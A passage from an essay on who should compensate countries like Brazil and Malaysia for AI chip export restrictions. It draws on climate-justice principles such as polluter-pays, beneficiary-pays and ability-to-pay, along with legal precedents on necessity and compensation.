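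Brazil, South Africa, India and China jointly said in 2021 that a unilateral border levy would be discriminatory and contrary to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The Paris Agreement lets India cut its emissions more slowly than Germany because India is poorer and has emitted less per person, yet the levy charges Indian steel the same carbon price as German steel. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated that year that a levy of $44 a tonne would raise incomes in developed countries by $2.5 billion and reduce them in developing countries by $5.9 billion, and it expected only a very small fall in global emissions. The estimate predates the final law, so it is a better guide to who gains and loses than to the amounts.

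The EU replies that the levy applies to products, not countries, and that European producers pay the same carbon price. Importers can also deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so India could tax its own steelmakers and keep the revenue. This is a strong answer to the charge of discrimination under Article 3.5 but a weaker one to the CBDR objection, because under CBDR countries in different positions need not carry the same burden. India would also have to adopt the kind of policy the EU prefers in order to keep the revenue.

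An obvious compromise is to keep the levy and send the money back. In 2022 the European Parliament voted for the EU to give the least developed countries at least as much as the certificates bring in. The final law promises them support but does not set aside any of the revenue. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed putting three quarters of it, about €1.4 billion a year, into the EU's own budget, and in December it proposed using a quarter of the early revenue to help European producers. If the proposals pass in that form, some of the revenue will be reserved for European producers but none for the least developed countries, such as Mozambique.

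The dispute is still open. At the climate summit in Belém in November 2025, governments repeated the wording of Article 3.5 and agreed to hold talks on trade and climate in 2026, 2027 and 2028.

The levy is in some ways milder than a chip restriction. A mill can reduce its bill by emitting less, whereas a Brazilian university can do almost nothing to shorten the wait for a licence. The levy also raises money that the EU could hand back, while Washington would have to find compensation elsewhere because a licence requirement raises none. If the EU, which accepts CBDR, would not commit even this revenue to poorer exporters, excluded countries should not expect the principle alone to get them much from the United States.

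### Calls to apply the principle to AI

In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the first UN conference of that name, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked by name for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to be a "ground norm" of international AI governance. The forum and the Global South Alliance repeated the demand in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation for eastern and southern Africa. Both are networks of civil-society groups from developing countries that work on digital rights and justice (Lean, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, 2026).

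The groups mainly argue from contribution. They point to what the AI industry has taken from the South, such as cheap labour for training models, minerals, land, energy and water, and to trade, tax and patent rules that favour rich countries. They do not mean contribution to the danger that chip rules are supposed to reduce. In return, they want rich countries to underwrite locally led AI infrastructure and models. They also want a publicly financed network of research centres, which they call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, to give researchers in developing countries computing power.

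Neither text calls for compensation for export controls or bans on models. The joint statement came out days after Washington lifted its ban on Fable 5 but does not mention the ban. The groups accept restrictions in principle and want binding rules, a precautionary approach and a moratorium on systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

In 2022, Ray proposed an overhauled version of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) for AI, but her proposal concerns the carbon emissions of data centres, so it is an extension of climate policy.

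The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for similar help, usually without relying on the principle. Its *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for more access to AI and a share in its benefits, and its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue". A May 2026 policy brief for the South Centre by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish asks for finance, technology transfer and training without mentioning CBDR. The brief also supports the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries. At $5 million per megawatt, the lowest Asian building cost in the brief, the whole fund would pay for 600 megawatts of data centres without chips, about a twentieth of what Malaysia alone has planned.

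Governments have made similar requests. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) reports that the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, want training, accessible technology, open-source systems that suit local needs, and a real say in AI governance.

It makes sense that most of them ask for capacity. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) cites UN figures showing that 23 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income ones. For a country in that position, a cap of 50,000 advanced chips is a remote concern, and money for cables and teachers would do more good than compensation for chips it would not have bought. Brazil and Malaysia, by contrast, have industries that want the chips now. An AI version of Article 4.8, with funding for bystander countries that a restriction sets back, would help them most, but nobody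 seems to have proposed one.

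## Who created the risk, compared with carbon emissions

The contributor-pays principle requires those who created a risk to bear the cost of dealing with it. Philosophers have examined it thoroughly in relation to climate change, where they usually call it the polluter-pays principle. Their main objections to it are less serious for AI, but working out how much each contributor owes is much harder.

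### Why polluters should pay

*Global environment and international inequality* (Shue, 1999) begins with the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents everywhere teach their children. People who have to pay for cleaning up will avoid messes that cost more than they are worth. The rule is also fair, because someone who keeps the benefits of an activity and leaves the costs to others gets richer at their expense and without their consent. Shue thinks the others may demand that this person carry extra burdens at least until the person has given up that advantage.

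Shue applies this to the industrial countries. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) reports that the United States alone has emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850. That is more than the total for the 133 lowest-emitting countries, where over 3 billion people live.

Rich countries sometimes reply that poor ones have gained from industrialisation too, for instance through new medicines. Shue answers that poor countries had to pay for most of these benefits, often with borrowed money. The same answer applies to Nvidia's chips, which Brazilian companies buy, but not to models that anyone can download for free.

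*Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (Caney, 2005) separates the cost of limiting climate change, such as giving up cheap coal, from the cost of living with it, such as building sea walls. A Brazilian university that waits for its chips is bearing the first kind of cost, the cost of prevention, and it bears that cost even if no AI catastrophe ever happens. The contributor-pays argument for compensating the university is that AI developers have made something dangerous enough to need controls, so they should cover what the controls cost other people, just as the owner of a fierce dog should pay for the fence.

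### Ignorance, dead emitters and states

A factory owner in 1880 could not have known that burning coal would warm the planet. Shue accepts that it would be unfair to punish him, for instance by charging double damages. But Shue thinks it is fair to make the owner pay for the damage he caused, because making others clean it up treats them as his servants. This resembles strict liability, which makes people pay for damage even if they were not at fault. Kingston's *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions* also examines strict liability as a reply to the objection that early emitters did not know about the harm. Caney asks why it is all right to send the ignorant a large bill if it is wrong to punish them. He thinks Shue's reply is based only on the interests of the people who suffer and leaves out those who have to pay.

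One way round the problem is to count only emissions since the science became clear, which the philosopher Peter Singer dates to 1990. This makes a big difference to what countries would owe. In one of several datasets compared in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026), the United States produced 18.2 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850 and China 12.6 per cent. Since 1990, the American share is 14.4 per cent and the Chinese share 18.8 per cent.

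Many of the emitters are also dead. Shue replies that their descendants are still connected to what they did. A baby born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better healthcare, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Caney points out that this argument rests on the beneficiary-pays principle, since the baby had not polluted anything.

The contributor-pays principle can still apply after individual emitters die if the polluter is a country, such as Britain, that still exists. But Caney objects that living Britons would then pay for decisions they had no part in and might have opposed. He also questions treating countries as the polluters, since households drive and heat their homes, companies burn fuel, and international institutions may encourage both. To charge only states, one has to show that these other contributors don't matter separately,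 perhaps because nobody can measure each household's emissions or because the state permitted those emissions.

Caney (2009) still gives the polluter-pays principle an important role, but argues that other principles are needed too. He would excuse a very poor polluter and charge it later if it became rich.

### How AI risk differs from carbon

Carbon dioxide ends up in the same atmosphere wherever it is emitted. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of the latest annual accounts of global emissions, estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. A tonne from São Paulo uses up as much of that allowance as a tonne from Texas, so a country's share of emissions is a fairly good measure of its share of the problem.

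An AI catastrophe might come from a single system. A careless laboratory with 3 per cent of the world's computing power could create more danger than a careful one with 30 per cent, and a thousand data centres that run translation software may create none. Investigators might be able to trace a disaster to one model and charge its developer for the whole loss, which is impossible with a flood or a drought. The cost of prevention is harder to assign, because governments restrict chips in response to what the whole industry might do. Developers would probably have to pay that cost as a group.

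Frontier AI developers are few, and nearly all of them still exist. They know which models they trained and roughly how much computing power they used. Unlike responsibility for carbon emissions, where many of the polluters have died, responsibility for AI risk does not have to be traced through generations of descendants, and for the most part it does not have to be assigned to countries instead.

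Few developers can claim they didn't know about the risk either. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who worked on image recognition in 2012 could fairly say they had no idea. Some developers think the danger is exaggerated, but they know about the evidence and disagree about what it shows. Charging only the companies that issued warnings would teach the others to keep quiet, so a better test is what a competent developer ought to know.

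### Shares of emissions and of AI

The table compares emissions with two measures of AI activity. The cumulative emissions come from Beynon and colleagues, who use the 2025 Global Carbon Budget, and the 2026 emissions come from CSIRO. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI computing power has ended up since 2022. The last row relies on a chart by the writer Poleg, who adds up the training computing power recorded in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

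| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 emissions, 1850–2024 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 59.9% |
| Fossil CO2 emissions in 2026 (projected) | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Computing power used to train frontier models | nearly all, together with China | nearly all, together with the US | very little |

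The European Union accounts for 16.7 per cent of cumulative carbon emissions, India for 3.7 per cent and Brazil for 1 per cent. If states shared the cost of a $1 billion fund in proportion to their cumulative emissions, the United States would owe $242 million and dozens of other countries would owe substantial amounts. If they shared it in proportion to their AI computing power, the United States would owe about $720 million and most countries almost nothing.

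But computing power is a crude measure of how much a country contributes to AI risk. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading laboratories, and much of that presumably goes on harmless things such as recommending videos. The estimate also counts chips by where they are, so an American company's data centre in Johor adds to Malaysia's share even if a Chinese developer rents it.

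Counting by owner has problems too. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a charge on owners would fall mainly on the companies that rent out chips. The ownership data also leave out chips smuggled into China.

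Training compute is closer to what matters, since it shows who builds the strongest models, but it does not show how carefully a company tests a model, protects its weights or decides who may use it. Counting models would be worse, because a modest university model would count as much as Fable 5. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, and training at that scale can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights was a thousand times higher.

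These shares are good evidence that American companies have contributed most to frontier AI and that countries like Brazil have contributed very little, but they are not good enough to determine exactly how much anyone should pay.

### Which danger the chip rule addresses

The US government could object that the table measures the wrong risk. It could argue that the contributors to the risk behind the November 2026 rule are Chinese companies, the Chinese government and the smugglers, so Brazil should seek compensation from China.

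Some evidence supports this view. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Some bystanders may have contributed too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but the gap doesn't prove that Malaysian officials knew about any smuggling.

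But Brazil need not accept that AI is dangerous only when China has it. If the fear is that a powerful model will help someone make a biological weapon, American developers are creating that risk too, and on a larger scale. If the fear is that China will overtake the United States militarily, Shue's argument might apply to the United States, which would be imposing costs on others without their consent to protect its own position.

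### Suppliers, investors and users

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has no competitor for the most advanced ones. Frontier AI would be far behind without these two companies, yet Taiwan and the Netherlands hardly contribute to the risk by the measures in the table. Carbon accounts treat suppliers the same way. They assign emissions to the country that burns the oil, so emissions from Norway's oil exports count against its customers.

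That seems a little too generous to TSMC and ASML, which know what their customers are building. But the two companies do not decide which models those customers train or what tests the models must pass, and the same chips are also put to many good uses. They probably owe something, but much less than the developers do.

A Brazilian whose blog posts ended up in a model's training data owes nothing, because nobody asked her and she could not have known the posts would be used that way. Talent is a slightly harder case. India educated many of the engineers who work in American laboratories, but it would be perverse to charge India for that, because the engineers chose their jobs and India lost their skills.

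Investors have much more choice. They know what a frontier developer does, and they can refuse to fund it or attach conditions. If a Gulf state's wealth fund buys a large stake in such a company, the state contributes to the risk and cannot claim to be an innocent bystander if a chip rule later affects it.

Users also help pay for the next model, much as drivers help pay for the next oil well. One subscriber makes practically no difference, and users don't need to be billed separately. If developers have to pay a charge, they will pass some of it on in their prices, so users will contribute roughly in proportion to how much they use. Brazilian users would therefore pay for part of any compensation to Brazil.

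### Publishers of open weights and would-be builders

A company that publishes a model's weights contributes more to the risk of misuse than one that keeps an equally strong model on its own servers, because users can remove the safeguards from open weights. But a heavy charge might persuade publishers to stop, and the excluded countries that the principle is supposed to help would be among the main losers. A better charge would depend on what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it, so the publishers of many open models would owe very little.

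Some governments might want to build dangerous systems but lack the chips. The contributor-pays principle gives no reason to charge them, since they have not created any risk. Their intentions may still be a good reason to refuse them chips.

Brazil's innocence may also be partly luck, but that does not weaken its claim. If Nvidia were a Brazilian company, Brazil might have joined the race and taken the same risks as the United States. Brazil is still not responsible for risks it only might have taken, just as a child who would have spilled paint if he'd had any doesn't have to clean up after his sister.

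### If one laboratory stopped, another would continue

Developers sometimes argue that they add nothing to the risk, because a competitor would soon build the same system if they stopped. Anthropic has used a related argument to explain why it exists, saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that they harmed him together. US courts have reached a similar result when two carelessly started fires merge and burn down a house. Each person who started one can be liable, even though the other fire would have been enough to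 destroy the house.

The excuse that a competitor would create the risk anyway is even weaker with AI, because the competitor has usually not built the system yet. A developer is responsible for the risk it creates even if another developer was about to create the same one.

Whether a laboratory is redundant depends on the kind of danger. Suppose three laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If one laboratory closes, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, so that laboratory was adding about a third of the risk. The fall would be smaller if the other two hired its staff and trained more models.

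Suppose that terrorists need help from only one capable enough model, and any of the three companies' models will do. Closing one company then barely reduces the risk. If each company paid only for the difference it made, each would pay almost nothing, although together they created the entire risk. Splitting the cost equally is more sensible. Closing one company may also delay the others, because they learn from its products, and even a few months can help people who are trying to fix vulnerable software.

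The fact that several laboratories create the same risk is a better argument about policy than about guilt. If only one has to pay, its customers may move to a competitor and leave the danger unchanged, so a charge should cover all the laboratories.

### Paying for harm that has not happened

Climate change is already doing damage, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe, so a developer might reasonably ask why it should pay anything yet.

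The cost of preventing harm from AI already exists. A dog's owner has to pay for a fence even if the dog never bites. Societies also often make people pay for risks in advance, as when drivers must buy insurance before they have hit anyone. Shue contrasts his own principle with the weaker polluter-pays rule that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974. The OECD rule only requires prices to include the future costs of pollution. It suits AI well because so little of the possible damage has happened yet.

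Setting the amount of the charge is a much bigger problem. If an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, the expected damage is $100 billion. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected damage is $100 million. Experts' estimates of the chance differ by at least this much, so a charge based on expected damage would be close to arbitrary. Brazil's costs from waiting for licences are also difficult to measure, but they are a far better basis for a charge.

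Charging a developer now is also easier to justify for risks it is already taking than for risks it may take later. A company training a frontier model this year is exposing people to danger now, while one that plans to train a model in 2030 may change its mind, run out of money, or find a safer method. The second company does not yet owe anything to excluded countries such as Brazil, though regulators can require it to save for future claims as a condition of starting.

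### Proposals to make developers answerable

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, calls on governments to hold frontier developers legally accountable for harm that the developers could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would not have to pay.

The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to apply strict liability to dangerous AI systems, so that victims need not prove carelessness. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe, because the damage would exceed the value of everything it owns. Weil therefore proposes collecting some of the money earlier, through additional damages in smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

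Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and causes $10 million of damage, and the evidence shows that releasing the agent also carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, so the court could order the developer to pay $110 million instead of $10 million. Insurers would then want to know how safe a model is before they cover its developer. But courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and their estimates might be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

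Neither proposal would do much about Brazil's present losses. Both would make developers pay people harmed by an AI system, but the Brazilian university is losing money because of a licence requirement. Liability might still help indirectly by making frontier AI safer, which would give governments less reason to restrict it.

### Companies or their home governments

Companies are the more natural target for a charge. They chose to build the systems and profit from them, and a charge gives them a reason to be more careful. Charging them also avoids much of the problem Caney raises, that citizens pay for decisions they opposed, since an American farmer who never uses AI would pay little or nothing.

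But the US government imposed the chip rule, not Anthropic or OpenAI. It also helped to create the race by allowing companies to build ever stronger models and by making American leadership in AI a national goal. A government that encourages an activity and then restricts foreigners because of its dangers should not leave the companies to pay the whole cost. Brazil would also find it much easier to deal with one government than with a dozen companies arguing over how much each should pay.

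Space law combines the two. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground in another country, without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The convention can also make a state liable for a private company's launch, and the United States requires its launch companies to carry insurance. A similar treaty for AI would let Brazil claim compensation from the United States, which could recover the money from the developers. The treaty would need American consent, which is very unlikely at present.

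Even that treaty might not cover the cost of prevention. In November 2022 Spain briefly closed part of its airspace because a Chinese rocket stage was falling back to Earth, and the closure delayed hundreds of flights. The treaty covers injuries and damage to property, and the rocket did no damage in Spain, so the airlines probably had no claim under it. They were in much the same position as the Brazilian university.

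## Paying because one benefits or because one can afford it

Under the beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles, Brazil could also ask for money without proving who made AI dangerous. But both principles can require payment from parties that did nothing to create the risk, including some excluded countries.

### Gaining from someone else's loss

*Distributing the burdens of climate change* (Page, 2008) argues that countries that grew rich on past emissions should pay for much of climate policy, because anyone who benefits from an activity should in fairness help to manage the damage it does, even if they did not cause it. By the same reasoning, a San Francisco landlord whose rents rose with the AI boom should contribute to keeping AI safe, even if he has never trained a model.

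The best argument for the principle that those who benefit should pay is probably a story in Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007). Four islanders, A, B, C and D, live off a root crop, and each needs 200 kilos a year. D secretly tries to divert the underground river to her own land, but she gets the engineering wrong, ruins her own harvest and kills herself. The water goes to B, who knew nothing about the plan and harvests 400 kilos instead of her usual 200. C has no harvest and will starve without help. A, who works much harder than the others, has her usual 700 kilos. A can spare the most, but Butt thinks B should feed C, because B's extra 200 kilos came from C's loss.

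The main objection is that nobody should have to pay for a benefit they did not ask for. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider imagines a man who pays a company to resurface his driveway, but an enemy switches the instructions and the company resurfaces a neighbour's instead. Fullinwider thinks the neighbour owes nothing. Butt replies that this seems right only because we imagine the neighbour paying the full price. If the work cost £500 and the neighbour would gladly have paid £200 for it, he can hand over £200 and be no worse off than before. On Butt's view, beneficiaries owe at most what they gained, and they may owe nothing if the wrongdoer pays.

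The June 2026 ban on Fable 5 probably sent some customers to OpenAI, which had not asked for them. If OpenAI made an extra $2 million, then under Butt's argument it would owe companies like Siglia at most $2 million, however much they lost, and it would owe them nothing unless the ban was unjust.

### Gains from a justified restriction

Butt's argument depends on injustice because he thinks people cannot sincerely condemn a wrong and also keep its proceeds. If a chip rule is justified, there is no wrong to condemn. *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’* (Butt 2014) considers whether the argument extends to other cases where one party involuntarily gains from another's loss. It often seems not to. If a storm closes a hotel and the guests move next door, few people would say the second hotel owes the first its extra profit.

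Some philosophers doubt that benefiting is enough to create a duty to pay, even when the benefit came from a wrong. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that innocent beneficiaries have a strong duty to give up their gains only if other factors are present. Barry and Wiens (2014) object that defenders of charging beneficiaries have neglected cases where doing so is implausible. SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that stands to gain from the November 2026 rule, may be such a case, because it would be strange to bill it for Malaysia's losses from a rule aimed at China.

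Unlike SMIC, the US government wrote the rule and decided whom to exempt. It gains bargaining power over every country that needs a licence and, if the rule works, a longer technical lead over China. The exempt American cloud companies may win customers from Malaysian operators who are still waiting for servers. These companies did not write the rule, but they accept the advantage when they use the exemption. Nvidia loses sales because of the rule, so it owes nothing as a beneficiary of it, although it may owe something for what it earns from AI in general.

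The rule improves safety by keeping chips away from dangerous users, not by raising the profits of American cloud companies. Washington could therefore tax the extra profit and give the money to the Malaysian companies that lost the business, without weakening the rule. Profit is also fairly easy to measure, unlike the neighbour's enjoyment of his new driveway, which only he knows. Bargaining power is also a gain, but nobody can put a price on it.

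### Do excluded countries owe something for their safety?

A defender of the chip rule can apply the beneficiary-pays principle to Brazil as well, since everyone gains from controlling a global risk. It seems unfair for Brazilians to benefit from the protection while others pay for it.

Philosophers call this idea the principle of fair play. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy* (2001), credits its first concise statement to H. L. A. Hart, who wrote in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty under common rules have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. For example, if the fishermen in a village all agree to catch less so that the stock can recover, one who keeps fishing as before treats the others unfairly, even if the stock recovers anyway.

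John Rawls added in 1964 that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits, not only received them. Simmons illustrates the difference by imagining that a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. Simmons would have benefited without accepting anything.

Robert Nozick rejected the principle with an example. Some neighbours set up a public address system, and each of them spends one day a year playing records and telling stories over it. You have enjoyed listening, and now they want you to take your turn. Nozick thinks you may refuse. A day of your time may be worth more to you than a year of entertainment. Even if it isn't, other people cannot give you something you did not ask for and then demand payment.

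Brazil can make the same reply, since it did not ask for the chip rule. It can also point out that the rule is hardly a joint enterprise, because Washington mostly restrains others, whereas the fishermen restrain themselves. The United States bears some of the cost through Nvidia's lost sales, but its cloud companies are exempt and its developers keep building frontier models. Hart gives the right to demand restraint to people who have accepted the same restrictions. The United States would have a much stronger claim on Brazil if it put comparable limits on its own developers.

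But safety differs from music over a loudspeaker because every country needs it and none can opt out of it. If only accepted benefits created obligations, nobody would owe anything for a programme that deflected an asteroid. Some defenders of fair play therefore do not require acceptance when a benefit is indispensable and nobody can be excluded from it. Page also thinks that benefits people could not refuse can create duties. This answers Nozick well if Brazil agrees that the danger is serious and that the rule reduces it, but less well if its government honestly doubts either.

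It still matters that Brazil did not choose the measure. Had Washington asked, Brazil might have proposed something cheaper that reduced the risk equally well, such as an exemption for small university orders. It is unfair to charge Brazil for the more expensive version without asking it first. Even if Brazil owes something for the added safety, that does not give Washington the right to decide how Brazil pays. Brazil might prefer to contribute by inspecting data centres and catching smugglers rather than by waiting for chips.

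Acting first is easier to defend in an emergency, when there is no time to negotiate. The November 2026 rule came eighteen months after Washington stopped enforcing the previous one, which left time to negotiate.

### Deducting the safety from the compensation

Washington could claim, more modestly, that Brazil need not pay for its safety, but that the value of that safety should be deducted from any compensation it is owed. This avoids most of Nozick's objection because nobody demands money from Brazil. Similarly, if Simmons sued the mad doctor for a week's lost wages, a court might reasonably take into account that he can now earn more.

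If the rule costs Brazil $1 billion a year but spares it $2 billion, as in the earlier example, deducting the full benefit from its compensation leaves Brazil with no claim. Full compensation would instead give Brazil its protection for free, and American taxpayers would pay for both countries' protection.

If Washington makes a full deduction for Brazil's safety but charges other countries nothing, Brazil pays for protection that they get for free. The rule makes Argentina, for example, as safe as Brazil, though Argentina is not among the five newly listed countries.

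Many American courts avoid a similar unfairness when the government takes part of a farm to build a road. They reduce the farmer's compensation if the rest of the farm gains something special, such as direct access to the road, but not for a general rise in land values, because the neighbours get that too. Safety from an AI catastrophe is also a general benefit.

A partial deduction seems fairer. Simmons suggests that each person's share of the burdens should match their share of the benefits. Suppose the safety is worth $100 billion to the world, including $2 billion to Brazil, and the rule costs the world $10 billion, including $1 billion to Brazil. Brazil gets 2 per cent of the benefit, so it should bear 2 per cent of the cost, or $200 million, and can still claim the other $800 million.

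The real figures would be as hard to estimate as the chance of a catastrophe, and if Washington did the estimating, it would have an obvious reason to overstate the safety benefit. If the rule mainly protects the United States against China, there is little benefit to deduct.

### Asking those who can afford it

In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) defends the ability-to-pay principle by comparing the alternatives. If nobody alive is to blame for some climate damage, either the rich pay to deal with it, the poor pay, or nobody does and the victims suffer. Innocent people bear a burden in every case, so the rich cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that they are innocent. They also have the least to complain about, because they can pay and still live well.

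Page's main objection is that the ability-to-pay principle ignores how a problem arose. He imagines that a few rich countries cause all of climate change by neglecting cleaner methods, while other rich countries stay clean. Under the principle, both groups pay at the same rate. If the principle were applied to AI, Norway would owe the same share of its wealth as the United States.

Caney accepts part of this objection. He would ask more of people whose wealth came about unjustly, because they cannot claim to be entitled to it, but he does not say how much more. Page adds that a country should not have to pay if it has only enough to meet its own people's basic needs, even if others are poorer.

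### When the excluded country is rich

Excluded countries differ greatly in what they can afford. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) contrast India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates with Fiji and the Caribbean states, which have far less capacity to develop or regulate AI. They count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. However, a country can have AI capacity without being wealthy, as India does with its large technology industry and low average incomes.

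Some excluded countries are richer than countries that might have to pay them. Switzerland and Singapore produce more per person than the United States. The United Arab Emirates produces more per person than Japan or Spain, which were both in the top tier of the 2025 rule.

Singapore could afford to lose $100 million to licence delays, so the ability-to-pay principle gives no reason to shift that loss to poorer taxpayers elsewhere. The principle may even require Singapore to help Indonesia, which is under the same licence requirement. Singapore could still object that equally rich countries such as Norway bear no such loss, and ask them to share it. It could also make a claim against those who created the risk or gained from the rule, because its wealth does not weaken such a claim.

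The ability-to-pay principle favours Indonesia over Singapore, which is richer, even if Singapore has lost more. It does little for the poorest countries in the dispute, because they were buying hardly any advanced chips before the restrictions.

National averages also hide rich people in poor countries. Page criticises climate schemes that exempt whole countries for this reason, noting that in 2008 India had 19 dollar billionaires and Brazil had 18. He prefers Greenhouse Development Rights, a proposal that leaves out the incomes of everyone below $9,000 a year when measuring a country's capacity to pay. An AI fund could likewise pay Malaysian universities and public hospitals before paying the shareholders of a large data-centre company.

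### Combining the principles

Caney and Page combine the principles in different orders. In Caney's version, polluters pay first, unless they are very poor. The rich then cover what he calls the Remainder, which is the damage caused by dead polluters, natural changes in the climate, and emissions that poor people need to make.

The Remainder should be smaller for AI, because nearly all the frontier developers still exist and many have plenty of money. It would include the shares of untraceable smugglers and bankrupt developers. The developers and the US government would pay most of what Brazil is owed, and rich countries, including Switzerland and perhaps Singapore, would pay the rest. Singapore could also claim from the developers, but would have little claim to help from the rich countries.

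The United States would probably refuse to pay, which would leave nearly the whole bill unpaid. Norway could fairly complain if it had to pay because the United States would not. But an Indonesian hospital that needs computing power would still need it, whoever ought to have paid. Rich countries could help the poorest claimants now and keep demanding the money from the United States. Page notes that Caney also wants the rich to discourage others from evading their duties.

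Page would instead start by picking out the countries that can afford to pay, then divide the cost among them by how much they have benefited, and finally adjust each share for how much they contributed to the problem. This order makes the threshold for being able to pay very important. He discusses an index from the charity Oxfam that exempted every country scoring below 0.9 on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Of the five countries newly listed in November 2026, only Singapore is above that line, so the other four would be exempt. But so would China, which has some of the world's strongest AI developers. Page similarly thinks the threshold is too high because it exempts large polluters. Caney's order handles China's case better, since a rich Chinese developer would have to pay regardless of the country's average income.

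Any mixed principle also needs weights. Oxfam gave contribution and ability equal weight, and Page complains that it offered no argument for doing so. The choice of weights makes only a modest difference to the American share. The United States has acquired about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and Oxfam's 2007 index put its share of ability to pay at 36 per cent. With equal weights, it would owe 54 per cent of the total. With a weight of 40 per cent on contribution, as in Greenhouse Development Rights, it would owe about 50 per cent, and with a weight of 60 per cent, about 58 per cent. These figures are rough and come from different years, but the United States would owe at least half under all three weightings.

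## When a justified restriction still calls for compensation

The principles for dividing costs matter only if someone owes compensation. People can owe money for things they were right to do, so a defender of the chip rule can't show that Washington owes nothing just by showing that it was right to impose the rule.

### The cabin and the dock

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard. She finds a locked cabin, smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. She is surely justified, since she might have died outside. Yet almost everyone would agree she owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture.

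Feinberg explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Someone infringes a right by acting against it, and violates it only if doing so is also wrong. The backpacker infringes the owner's property right without violating it, so he can charge her for the damage even though he cannot blame her for breaking in.

One could reply that property rights contain an exception for emergencies, so she infringed nothing. Feinberg answers that any money she sent would then be charity, whereas most people think of it as more like repaying a loan. He seems right, because people would think she had cheated the owner if she went home and never contacted him.

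The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910) is the classic legal example. In November 1905, a violent storm struck while a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. Petersen notes in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* that nobody disputed that the crew had taken reasonable care. The court still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. Two judges disagreed, arguing that anyone who lets ships use a dock accepts the risk of storms.

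Owners of older chips had no warning of the November 2026 rule, which weakens the argument that anyone who builds a business on American chips accepts the risk of American export rules.

Both cases fit a Malaysian company whose installed chips come under a new licence requirement, because it owns the chips just as Vincent owned his dock. They fit a Brazilian company less well if it has only ordered chips. Its claim must rest on either a right to trade, such as the one Fabre defends, or a principle of compensation that does not require ownership.

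### Nozick's principle of compensation

Robert Nozick offers such a principle in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might have a seizure at the wheel. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Almost everyone drives, but it is especially dangerous when this man does it.
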